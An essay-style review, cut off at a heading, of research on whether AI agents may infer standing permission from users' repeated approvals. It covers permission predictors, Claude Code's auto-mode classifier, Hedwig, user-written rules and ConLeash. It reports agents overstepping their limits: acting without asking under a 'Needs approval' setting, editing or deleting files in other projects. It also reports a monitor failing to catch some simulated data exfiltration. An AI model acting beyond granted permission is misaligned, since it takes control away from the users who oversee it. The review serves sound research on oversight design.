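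Overall accuracy does not show how often a predictor releases data that users refused to share. A program that always answered "share" would be right 69.3% of the time on this data, because most of the answers were "always", but it would release everything participants had refused. Without any of the user's earlier answers, the combined predictor was less accurate, at 66.9%, but released only 30.6% of the refused data. With answers from one to four earlier requests, its accuracy rose to 77.7%. With all the available history (between four and 16 requests), the share of refused data it released fell to 15.2%.

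Past permission answers are good evidence about future ones, much better than age or general attitudes. But all the answers came from one session of about 18 minutes, so they show only that people are fairly consistent over a short period. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that preferences may change with circumstances.

Some users were much easier to predict than others. The predictor was right every time for 12.7% of users, but its accuracy averaged 69.7% for the least predictable fifth. Accuracy was only 49.0% for one participant, who was generally willing to share data about smart-home devices, travel and health but tended to refuse social, financial and shopping requests. The researchers think the model wrongly applied this person's choices in each group of subjects to the other. Accuracy was 98.0% for a user whose answers barely varied between subjects. People who draw the most careful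 distinctions may therefore get the least reliable protection, even though they have told the assistant more about what they want.

### Acting only when confident

The predictor can make fewer mistakes if it decides only when it is confident and passes the other requests to the user. The share of requests it decides is its *coverage*. With a confidence threshold of 0.91, Wu and colleagues got 94.4% accuracy at 25.9% coverage. Of the 7,563 test decisions, the predictor would make about 1,960 and get about 110 of them wrong. The user would make the other 5,600.

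An agent that needs 20 pieces of data would then ask about 15 questions instead of 20, a modest saving for a system meant to spare people constant interruptions. A designer could lower the threshold to save more questions, but the predictor would have been right on only about 82% of the requests it passed back to the user. Wu and colleagues suggest setting different thresholds for different users or subjects, and leaving out kinds of data on which people disagree. A user might accept a low threshold for her music history but rule out prediction for her passport.

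The threshold depends on a confidence score that the language model gives itself. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research as showing that such scores are reliable, but the work they cite is less encouraging. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Pawitan and Holmes, 2024) reports a strong tendency for models to overstate their confidence. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports the same for all five models tested on 10,000 reasoning problems.

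The threshold can still work if the model is overconfident, as long as its scores rank likelier predictions above less likely ones. If the researchers have checked that predictions scored above 0.91 are right 94.4% of the time, it doesn't matter whether the scores themselves are too high or too low. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports that two families of models ranked their answers well in a small test on 100 trivia questions. A randomly chosen correct answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one about 95% of the time.

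But when Meyer and colleagues asked for the confidence score in different but equivalent words, 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. In a permission assistant, a developer who rephrased an instruction could therefore change which data the assistant sent without the user's approval, even though nothing about the user had changed. Trivia questions also have settled answers, whereas a user may not have decided whether a dating app may see her calendar until someone asks her.

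### Users who want to be asked

Wu and colleagues left the "ask me next time" answers out of the training data, so the predictor avoids the mistake in the lunch case of treating a yes for one occasion as a yes for the future. Other designs lack this safeguard. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and found two that update their policies whenever the user allows or denies an action, without giving her a way to prevent or reverse the update. They object to these systems' underlying assumption that "a one-time decision extrapolates to all future circumstances".

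However, leaving those answers out prevents the predictor from learning when a user wants to be asked. On average, participants chose "always" for 33.8% of the data and "never" for 10.7%. For the remaining 55.5%, they wanted the assistant to ask again next time. Participants who set rules in advance in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* chose "ask" 114 times out of 140. Wu and colleagues also dropped anyone who had given standing answers for fewer than five requests, which removed the roughly 20 people who had most consistently asked to be consulted. A lunch user who said "yes, but ask me next time" on ten Fridays would not be in the data.

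The confidence threshold doesn't make up for this, because the score reflects how sure the model is about whether the user would share the data, not whether she wants to decide. A user might share her home address whenever an assistant asks, but still want it to ask every time. The model would have good reason to be confident of a yes, so it would correctly predict her answer and share the address without asking.

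Suppose the assistant handles 1,000 data requests that follow the average rates: the user would answer "always" to 338, "never" to 107 and "ask me next time" to 555. If the predictor is confident equally often in all three groups, it decides 259 requests without asking. The user wanted to be asked about roughly 144 of these. Of the other 115, the predictor gets about 109 right. Only 42% of its automatic decisions would then be both correct and wanted by the user, although its measured accuracy is 94.4%.

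The real figure could be higher, because the model may be less confident about data that people hesitate to share permanently. Wu and colleagues didn't test this, but they already have the answers needed to do so. They could train a predictor to choose between sharing, refusing and asking, and count it as an error whenever the predictor decides for someone who wanted to be asked. Asking an unnecessary question would be a less serious error than wrongly predicting "always", which would release the person's data.

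A product can have an "ask me" setting and not always follow it. When Michael and Roesner examined Anthropic's Claude chatbot in May and June 2026, it offered "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval" for each permission. With "Needs approval" selected, it sometimes acted without asking, and in one case it created an email draft. When the researchers asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. A chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it. A draft is harmless, and the inference may have been reasonable if the prompt called for one. But the user had chosen to be asked, and she couldn't turn off the inference without blocking the tool entirely.

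### Agreeing to be predicted

A defender of Wu and colleagues could reply that the user would choose to turn on a permission assistant. Participants knew they were training one, and Wu and colleagues intend users to keep control over whether to accept its decisions. Agreeing to such a system is a standing permission, much like setting a do-it threshold on one of Maes's agents. If a user turns the assistant on knowing it will sometimes guess wrong, a wrong guess doesn't necessarily violate her permission.

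This is a good reply, but how much it justifies depends on what she agreed to. "Decide for me when you are confident" covers a great deal of data that she hasn't thought about. She would understand the offer better if the assistant told her that, in tests at full coverage, it released about one in seven of the items people had refused to share, and that it could not recognise when they would have liked to be asked. She might accept that for entertainment and turn it down for finance. She would also need a way to change her mind, although this could only stop future sharing. Wu and colleagues leave the design of such controls to future work, and Michael and Roesner found that only six of the 21 systems they surveyed clearly let users change or revoke a permission.

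The defender could also question whether a person's past answers are the right standard. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025), language models decided on apps' requests for access, and users then reviewed the cases where the model had disagreed with them. Users preferred the model's choice in 27% to 64% of those cases, depending on the kind of task. Participants might likewise accept, on reflection, some of the 350 disclosures that Wu and colleagues' predictor got wrong.

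That result supports letting the assistant argue with the user, but not letting it overrule her. Users in that study saw the model's choice and could say whether they preferred it. The model also often overrode decisions that would have led to security violations, so some of its value came from refusing access that users had granted. An assistant can act on a predicted refusal more safely than on a predicted grant, because if it holds back her passport scan and tells her, she can still release it.

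The predictor can also help the assistant choose which standing permissions to propose. If it predicts that the user would answer "always" for her dietary requirements, the assistant can ask once whether it may share them with any restaurant she books. This would remove fewer questions than full automation, because the assistant would still have to ask about data for which she never gives a standing answer.

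If a user has answered "yes, but ask me next time" on ten Fridays, a predictor that could learn from all four possible answers would forecast the same answer on the eleventh. As it got better at predicting her answers, it would become more certain that it should ask.

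## Repeated approvals in coding agents

A coding agent edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer to carry out a task she has described. It usually asks her permission before an action that could do damage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the number of these decisions at dozens or hundreds a day. The developer has told the agent that it may act, whereas the lunch user only ever asked for noodles. A hundred of her approvals therefore look like much better evidence of standing permission than ten lunch orders, but how good that evidence is depends on which kind of approval she chose and whether she read the request.

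### What each answer saves

Before Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs a project's tests, it shows the user the command `npm test`, a short description and four options. "Yes" allows the command once. "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *" saves a rule for every later session in the same repository, the folder that holds the project's code and history. The third option switches to auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions in the user's place, and the fourth is "No".

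GitHub's Copilot CLI also distinguishes one-time approval from approval for the rest of the session. GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* describes a third choice that some prompts offer, "don't ask again in this repo".

| Answer | What it covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: "Yes" | This action | Once |
| Claude Code: "don't ask again" for a shell command | Commands that match the rule in the prompt | All later sessions in the repository |
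| Claude Code: longer approval of file edits | File edits | Until the session ends |
| Copilot CLI: "Yes" | This command | Once |
| Copilot CLI: approve the tool for the session | Any use of the tool | Until the session ends |
| Copilot CLI: "don't ask again in this repo" | The kind of action approved | Later sessions in the repository |
| Copilot CLI: permanent approval of a web address | Everything on that domain | All later sessions, in any folder |

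A longer-lasting answer is a standing permission, and it can cover much more than the action on the screen. In GitHub's example, an agent asks to delete one file with the `rm` command. If the developer approves the tool for the session, the agent can then run any `rm` command without asking, including one that deletes everything in the folder. Claude Code offers its longer-lasting options only when the prompt can show everything they would allow. This rule is better because the developer can read the limits of what she is granting, though she has to know that the asterisk in `npm test *` stands for any text.

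A plain "Yes" to a coding agent's permission prompt approves only that one action. If the prompt also offers "don't ask again" and a user picks "Yes" ten times, that is evidence that she wants the agent to keep asking, provided she noticed the other option. If she always presses the first option on the list, her choices are weak evidence of whether she wants to be asked.

Even a session-long approval can be accidental. In older versions of Claude Code, a developer typing a comment on a file edit could press Shift+Tab and approve the action for the rest of the session. The program also discarded her comment, which might have explained what she wanted.

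### How closely developers read

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permission, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. These groups overlap, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects.

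About a third of the respondents (33.6%) had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after the agent kept asking for similar ones. Another said they had three hours to deliver some work and shipped the code without reading any of it. Because repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline, the researchers don't treat it as a wish to delegate.

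Another 22.4% said they refuse blanket permission and prefer to answer each time. A developer in this group who approves nearly everything would leave the same approval log as someone who never reads the prompts, although the two want opposite things from the agent.

Users' attention also depends on the request. Among respondents, 76.6% said they look more closely when the agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Approval of a deletion is therefore probably better evidence of what a user wants than approval of a routine command, but an agent that only counts approvals treats the two as equal.

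These answers are self-reported and not very consistent. In answer to another question, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, many more than said they read requests carefully. The researchers suspect that more people have become less careful than reported it. They recruited volunteers through their contacts and social media, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about permissions. Above all, a survey can't measure how often people approved actions they would have refused if they had read the requests.

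### What a click is worth

An approval is better evidence of what a developer wants if she reads the request first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful developer approves 98% of the actions she wants and 10% of those she doesn't. Her approval is 0.98/0.10 = 9.8 times as likely if she wants the action as if she doesn't. If the agent starts with even odds, her approval raises the probability that she wants the action from 0.5 to 0.91. A second developer approves 98% of both kinds without reading the requests. Her approval is equally likely whether or not she wants the action, so the probability stays at 0.5 however often she approves.

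A coding agent usually doesn't know whether a developer reads its requests or approves them by reflex. Suppose there is a one in five chance that she approves everything by reflex, and that otherwise she reads every request. Her first approval of an action is then about 3.6 times as likely if she wants the action as if she doesn't, and two approvals in a row are about 4.8 times as likely. This ratio never rises above 5, even after a thousand approvals, because a reflexive developer would approve every time whether or not she wanted the action. A refusal would be far more informative, since a reflexive developer almost never refuses.

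Overall approval rates don't show which kind of developer is typical. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and the company's August 2026 article puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic takes such a high rate as a sign that many people click reflexively, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. But the careful reader in the example would approve about 94% of requests if 5% of them were for unwanted actions, and about 97% if 1% were, so either figure could come from people who read every request.

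Researchers can tell careful developers from reflexive ones only if they know which requests are unwanted. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor working for Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt partway through each coding session with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run whatever the tester answered. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

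If developers approve 97% of ordinary requests and 86.4% of dangerous ones, an approval is about 1.1 times as likely for an ordinary request as for a dangerous one. Ten independent approvals would have a combined likelihood ratio of about 3, which is still weaker evidence than one approval from a developer who reads requests carefully.

This estimate combines real users with testers working in a test environment, who had no code of their own to lose. A developer would probably check a command more carefully if it could delete her own work. Anthropic also published the result to support making auto mode the default. Still, a developer would have to refuse about half of the dangerous commands for the ratio to reach even 2.

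Developers seem to use their judgement when the agent asks them to approve something more substantial than a single command. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may be wrong more often than commands, but approval of a plan is probably still better evidence of what a developer wants than approval of one of the many commands that carry it out.

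Even when a user reads a request carefully before approving it, her approval shows only that she wanted that action at that time. Like many of the people Wu and colleagues surveyed, she may still want to be asked next time.

### Turning the prompts off

Some developers respond to frequent prompts by turning them off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had reached 750 sessions. The default at the time was to ask about each action, so these users had chosen to let the agent proceed without asking. Clicking "Yes" many times had not given the agent that permission.

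It is less clear why experienced users switch off approval prompts more often. Anthropic suggests that users gradually come to trust the agent and supervise it differently. In support, it reports that experienced users interrupt the agent in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. This is a reasonable reading, but fatigue could also lead people to switch off the prompts, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

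About 7% of interruptions came from people who had to stop the agent so they could take the next step themselves, such as testing the code or saving a version of it. Like the lunch user who wants to place her own order, they cared about who did the work.

Fatigue can also make explicit permissions too broad. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python script, which in practice lets it do almost anything on the computer. A developer who writes such a rule to stop the prompts has given permission, but she may not have thought about most of what it allows.

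### Auto mode

Auto mode deals with fatigue by having a language model approve or block actions in the developer's place. Most actions never reach this model. The agent can freely read files, edit those in the project folder, and do whatever the developer's narrower rules allow, but Claude Code ignores rules broad enough to permit almost any command. The model reviews the remaining actions, such as most shell commands and edits outside the project, in two stages. The first stage makes a quick decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding.

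The classifier receives the developer's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something it shouldn't. It is instructed to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the developer says otherwise. If she asks the agent to "clean up my branches", for example, she hasn't authorised it to delete a batch of them. Auto mode is therefore meant to base permission on what she has said, not on how often she approves actions.

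Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Because there were only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such cases could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

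In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Sometimes it relied on an earlier approval of a similar action. Anthropic comments that "one approval isn't a pattern", but repeated one-time approvals wouldn't be standing permission either.

Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, far more than the paid testers did, including 800 that a tester had approved. It let through only six that a tester had refused. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Developers had chosen the mode themselves, so differences in their tasks may explain part of that gap.

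These results support using auto mode to protect against dangerous commands, but an agent can overreach without doing anything dangerous. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others as well. Another found that an agent with full permission created extra files and edited the project's introductory document. Auto mode allows edits like these without consulting the classifier if the files are in the project folder, because the developer can review them later through version control, though she has to notice them before she can undo them.

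Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had set another default. In an update on 22 October, Anthropic announced a similar change for most of its Claude apps. A developer who had never chosen a mode used to approve actions one by one, and now has to opt out of auto mode to keep doing so. She gets a notice and can switch back with a keyboard shortcut, so she is better off than the user in the lunch example, whose assistant changed its default without telling her. But if she dismisses the notice as quickly as she approved permission prompts, not switching back is weak evidence that she agreed to the change.

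### Learning when to ask

One argument for learning from approvals is that developers can't specify in advance how much they want to oversee. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, in which 11 preferred the agent to check with them at important milestones and two wanted it to check only when something risky or unexpected happened. Shukla and colleagues argue that these preferences change as developers gain or lose trust and move between tasks, so an agent should learn from their responses. Fewer prompts could also make the answers more useful, since Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands more often before they had seen many.

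Hedwig, a prototype coding agent, first checks hard constraints, such as a ban on changing files in a certain folder, which no number of approvals can override. It then scores each proposed action from 13 features using logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes or no. The features include the size of the change, how much of the code it affects, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. Hedwig adjusts the weights of these features after each of the developer's decisions. Five approvals of edits to a utility file make it less likely to ask about that file in later sessions, while three refusals on a file that defines how other programs connect make it more likely to ask.

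In the published demonstration, Hedwig silently allowed actions that scored above 0.90. It allowed those between 0.20 and 0.90 but listed them for the developer to inspect afterwards, and it stopped to ask about those below 0.20. Some fixed checks also applied.

If the score is close to the probability that she would approve, Hedwig can take an action she would refuse three times in four. Under Horvitz's rule, acting at 0.20 makes sense only if a wrong action does at most a quarter as much harm as a right one does good. That may be true of an edit she can easily undo, but Hedwig doesn't yet account for whether an action is reversible.

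Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks with 11 changes to files. They simulated a cautious developer, who refused changes to interfaces, data models and configuration, and a permissive one, who approved 19 of 20 changes. They trained Hedwig on 20 invented decisions from each developer, repeated three times. For comparison, they gave Claude Code written instructions describing the same preferences. A separate language model judged which changes an agent should ask about.

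| Simulated developer | Questions needed | Hedwig's questions | Claude Code's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | 6, including all 4 needed | 2, both needed |
| Permissive | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Claude Code missed two changes its instructions explicitly told it to check. This supports the case for enforcing a developer's limits outside the language model. However, the comparison excluded Claude Code's built-in permission prompts, which could have given the cautious developer a chance to refuse those changes. The researchers ran each condition only once, without real developers, and describe the evaluation as illustrative.

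In a separate exercise with simulated developers, Hedwig's weight on risky types of change moved in the opposite direction from what the developers' behaviour would suggest. After 15 decisions, it had shifted towards automatic approval for the cautious developer and away from it for the permissive one. Other weights may have compensated, but a developer who looked at this one to find out what Hedwig had learned about her could easily be misled.

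Hedwig addresses some of the objections to learning from approvals. It keeps what it learns within one repository and distinguishes between kinds of change, so approving edits to tests doesn't loosen the checks on everything else. The developer can see which preferences it has inferred, and can withdraw its freedom to act in one area without erasing the rest of what it has learned. It also records how carefully she reviews changes, which a count of approvals leaves out.

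Hedwig doesn't solve the problem of fatigue. It infers that a developer prefers fewer check-ins if she approves at least 90% of actions. The average Claude Code user would meet that threshold, whether the approval rate is 93% or 97%. So would the careful reader in the earlier example, at 94%, even if she wanted to see every request. The evaluation didn't simulate a tired developer who approves changes she would have refused after reading them, so it can't show how Hedwig would treat her.

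Shukla and colleagues suggest giving more weight to recent decisions so that the agent can follow changes in a developer's preferences. This would help if the developer had grown to trust the agent. But if she had grown tired of its questions, the agent would give the most weight to the approvals she had considered least carefully.

When a developer types a rule, Hedwig shows her its interpretation and asks her to confirm it. It could also ask her to confirm preferences it infers from her clicks. For example, after she approves a fifth edit to the same file, it could ask whether she wants to see the sixth. If she reads that question, her answer will be better evidence about standing permission than the five approvals were.

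## Standing rules set by users

The lunch user could give standing permission by writing a rule such as "Order noodles every Friday, for no more than $15, until the end of December." The assistant would then not have to infer permission from her ten orders. But this helps only if people are willing to write such rules. In one recent experiment, most of the rules people wrote postponed the decision.

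### Allow, ask or never

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports Ting Yan's study of 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. Each supervised a fictional assistant through a scripted day of emails, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. The user's tasks called for 11 of the 18 actions the assistant proposed. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions to help with the trip's budget.

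One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. A second group of 44 had an automated reviewer, a language model that allowed eight actions itself and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participants. The remaining 35 wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. If they chose "ask", they later saw the same prompts as everyone else.

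| | Approved every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people who wrote their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action, and 14.5 points less than those with automated review. Only the first difference remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment ended. Among people recruited before those additions, the gaps were 25.0 and 19.0 points, but only 16 of them had written rules.

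Prompts fell from 18 to 10.9 per person, but the rules accounted for only about two of the roughly seven actions that no longer needed a prompt. The other five fell outside all four categories, so they ran automatically whatever the participant had written. The saving in total time was too small to be reliable, though it might grow over months of use because people write the rules only once.

The rules settled so little because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask". They set 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Of the 35 participants, 16 chose "ask" in all four categories. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group by hand during the day, and the other 15 ran under "allow" rules.

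### Preference and commitment

Yan explains this as a gap between preference and commitment. Someone who writes a standing rule has to state her preference and also commit to an answer for cases she hasn't seen. If she chooses "ask", she states a preference for deciding case by case without committing to any answer.

Yan asked participants to judge two examples in each category before they wrote any rules. In 66 of the 140 pairs, they gave different answers to the two examples, and 53 of those pairs led to an "ask" rule. That is sensible, since neither "allow" nor "never" would have fitted both examples. In another 22 pairs, the participant answered "allow" twice or "never" twice, but only 11 of these led to the matching rule. Participants may have been wise not to turn their answers into a matching rule in the other 11, since two examples are little basis for a policy on all spending.

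Participants didn't always stick to their first answer. In 56 cases, a participant had said beforehand that the assistant should never take a particular action, had then chosen "ask" for its category, and was asked about that action during the day. They approved it in 24 of those cases, where a "never" rule would have blocked it. It is hard to tell which answer was closer to what they wanted, because the prompt showed them the details of the situation, but they may have approved it without much thought.

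Yan's description of the result as weaker protection needs qualification, because an action counted as overreach if the assigned task didn't call for it, whatever the participant thought of it. Someone who reads the prompt and agrees to pay $25 for a lounge pass has given one-time permission for that purchase. In the terms of the lunch case, none of the 148 actions ran without permission. The experiment measured how readily people agree to extras, which is a different problem from an assistant that never asks.

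Oddly, though, people who had just written rules were the most likely to approve overreach. They approved 66.8% of the prompts about it, compared with 40.3% in the group asked to approve every action and 46.1% in the group with automated review. Their approval rate was also the highest for each of the seven actions.

Selection explains part of this gap. Participants who chose "never" for private information saw no prompts about it, so those who did see them were probably more willing to agree. But the gap remains in the final counts, which include everyone. The assistant read private messages in 19 of 35 cases in the rules group (54%) and 12 of 34 in the group asked to approve every action (35%). All the private-information actions in the script were overreach, so "never" would have been a perfect rule for that category, though participants couldn't know this. If all 35 had chosen it, the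 share of overreach that ran would have dropped from 60% to 46%, still above the 40% in the group without rules.

People who have written rules may assume that anything still reaching them has already passed a check. Yan's study can't test this guess because the groups differed not only in who wrote the rules, but also in when they decided, how broad their decisions were, and which actions led to a prompt. To isolate the effect of authorship, a researcher could give some participants rules copied from somebody else and see whether they approved as much as participants who wrote their own. Nobody had real money or messages at stake, which may have made all three groups more relaxed than they would be at home.

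Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, so a user who has written rules can't judge from how in control she feels whether the rules have any effect.

An "ask" rule about spending would make the system ask the lunch user the same question every Friday. But someone who won't let the system spend money freely might happily let it order noodles on Fridays without asking. Yan notes that participants may have chosen "ask" because the categories were too coarse, and suggests, among other remedies, that the system look for a pattern in a user's approvals and propose a narrow rule for her to confirm. If she keeps approving messages to one person, for instance, it could offer to stop asking about that person and keep asking about everyone else.

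### An approval with a boundary

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people are more willing to give a lasting approval when its scope is narrow. The paper's program, ConLeash, sits between an agent and the outside tools it calls through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting the two. Many agents offer only one lasting option for such a tool, "always allow", which covers everything the agent later does with it. ConLeash reuses an approval only within a boundary the user has seen.

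Suppose a user asks her agent to answer a customer's question about a product, and the agent plans to search the folder `/project/sales/` for prices.

1. ConLeash intercepts the call before it runs. A language model describes it in four parts: where the information comes from (the sales folder), where it goes (the agent's own working context), whether it is sensitive (no), and what the call does (read).
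2. A logic program compares this description with the rules the user already has. It finds neither a ban nor an earlier approval that covers the search.
3. ConLeash therefore asks her, and offers boundaries of different sizes, such as the current file or the whole sales folder.
4. She chooses the folder, and ConLeash saves that boundary as a rule.

From then on, a call runs without a question if every one of its four parts lies within the saved boundary. If the new call has source s, destination d, sensitivity τ and effects E, and the saved rule has s′, d′, τ′ and E′, the condition is

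s ⊑ s′ and d ⊑ d′ and τ ⊆ τ′ and E ⊆ E′,

where ⊑ means "lies within". One part out of bounds is enough to bring back the question.

| The agent's next call | Part outside the boundary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search the sales folder again | None | Runs |
| Search `/home/` | Source | Asks |
| Delete a file in the sales folder | Effect | Asks |
| Read a password file in the sales folder | Sensitivity | Asks |

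If two saved rules fit a call equally closely and disagree, ConLeash asks as well.

The user can also write bans in ordinary language, and no approval overrides them. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user has banned sending external recipients any file from outside `/project/`. The agent later finds a sensitive file in `/home/`, compresses it and tries to email the archive. ConLeash treats the archive as sensitive because the original file was, and blocks the email without asking the user.

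Li and colleagues tested ConLeash with 16 people, recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn. Each worked through three recorded tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary prompts that offered "allow", "deny" and "always allow". In the ConLeash tasks, 41.9% of the agent's calls ran without a prompt because they fell inside a boundary the participant had already accepted. Participants chose a bounded "always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% for the unbounded version in ordinary prompts. Fifteen of the 16 preferred ConLeash, and the other had no preference.

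Only 26 of the 140 rules in Yan's study settled anything in advance. Compared with that, the 46.3% suggests that people will commit when they can see what they are committing to, but the two studies differ too much for a direct comparison. Li and colleagues' participants were mostly regular users of AI agents and decided with a real request in front of them, whereas Yan's had to imagine the day ahead.

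Another possible explanation for part of the increase is that ConLeash offers several lasting options where the ordinary prompt offers one, so even someone clicking at random would choose a lasting option more often. The participants also may not have behaved as they usually do. Thirteen of the 16 said they use "always allow" just to get rid of prompts, yet they chose it for fewer than one in seven of the ordinary prompts in the study, which a researcher moderated over a video call.

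The 41.9% counts all calls that fell inside a boundary, whether or not the participant would have wanted each one. On 984 artificial sequences of tool calls, ConLeash made the right decision at 98.2% of steps, but the researchers worked out the right decisions by simulating ConLeash's own procedure. The 98.2% therefore measures how consistently the program applies its boundaries, not whether users would draw them in the same places.

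A test on 50 recorded work sessions from six developers is more informative, although the researchers again used their own definition of a boundary to label the calls. They counted 291 occasions on which an agent went beyond what the developer had authorised. ConLeash caught 278 of them, Claude Code's auto mode caught six, and ordinary "always allow" settings caught none. In one session, an agent working in one project deleted a folder in another, and auto mode allowed it as a local file operation. Li and colleagues don't fault auto mode for these misses, because it is designed to judge whether an action is dangerous in itself, and most of these actions weren't.

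### Recognising what a rule covers

A user's ban on spending works only if the program can recognise spending. Separately from the experiment, Yan built a working program with finer categories than the four the participants used. A language model labels each tool by the type of action it can take, how sensitive its data is, and whether it affects anything beyond the user's own accounts and files. The program then applies the user's rules to those labels. Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The program failed to stop 14% of the tools of the banned type and stopped 4% of the others. When it referred its least certain classifications to the user, the share of banned tools it failed to stop fell to 11%, but the share of other tools it stopped rose to 7%. The model had misclassified the remaining missed tools with high confidence.

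ConLeash has the same weakness. Its logic program decides every case by fixed rules, but a language model first has to describe the call. Participants wrote 48 bans, and ConLeash enforced 45. The other three were worded too vaguely for it to parse, such as "don't touch my photos". In the artificial tests, it also missed violations of clear bans. It couldn't enforce a rule against adding outsiders to calendar events, because its rule language can't distinguish an outsider's email address from a colleague's.

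This limit would affect a rule for the Friday lunch. The four parts of a boundary describe where information comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and what the call does to it, and the user can narrow them further to a particular file or folder. Because none of these parts covers price or day of the week, a $12 bowl of noodles and a $60 banquet from the same restaurant would look alike. A shopping assistant could use the same containment check with dimensions such as dish, restaurant, price and day, but its designer would have to choose them and guess which differences a user cares about.

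### From one decision to a broader rule

A user who approves a single action hasn't said how far the approval extends, so any program that saves it as a rule must decide. Li and colleagues discuss an ideal version of ConLeash that would keep the smallest set of rules consistent with all of the user's decisions. If a user has always allowed the agent to read `main.py` and `utils.py`, this version would replace the two approvals with one rule for every non-sensitive file in the project.

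As in the lunch example, the shorter rule fits both approvals, but so would many others, and she may have agreed because she knew what was in those two files. Armstrong and Mindermann found that simplicity is a poor guide to what a person values, and there is no reason to expect it to be a better guide to what she has permitted. The version Li and colleagues built avoids this problem by listing a few wider boundaries for the user to choose from, so a broader rule applies only if she picks it.

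*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) compares six designs for a permission assistant that involve the user in different ways. The tests ran in a system also called Janus, across three scenarios with simulated users. One design turned a single decision into a broader rule. In Yan's summary of the result, a rule that suits one case may not fit a later one.

*Janus* opens with an example in which someone writes to the user's inbox asking for the details of a family reunion. Often only the user knows whether the sender is a relative. Suppose she recognises her cousin and says yes. Her decision fits both "send family news to people who ask for it" and "send reunion details to this cousin". If a stranger asks for the address the following week, only the second rule leads to a refusal, which is what she would have chosen.

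Mistakes are also harder to notice when a rule is too broad. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes how Janus checks the saved rules first and passes on only the calls they don't approve, so the stranger's request never reaches the permission assistant, which could have consulted the user. If a rule is too narrow, the user gets an unnecessary question and can widen the rule then.

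*Janus* used simulated users, so it can't show how often real people end up with rules that don't fit. Brigham and colleagues did find that user input can considerably strengthen privacy and security, that help from AI can make the decisions less demanding, and that designers have to allow for user fatigue. No design did best in every scenario, which is a reason to doubt that any single setting for how far one approval should extend would suit every case.

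A program can draft a rule and leave its limits for the user to decide. In *AC4A* (2026), a system for controlling what agents can access, the user can type something like "grant access to calendar for July to see my schedule", and a language model turns it into a formal permission. She can review and edit the permission before it takes effect. AC4A can also draft permissions from a task she has described. A lunch assistant could use ten past orders to draft a permission to buy the same noodles from the same restaurant, on Fridays only, for up to $15. The order history is very useful for filling in those details, and the user would only have to read one line and change whatever was wrong. If she ignores the draft, the assistant gets no new permission.

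### Ending a permission

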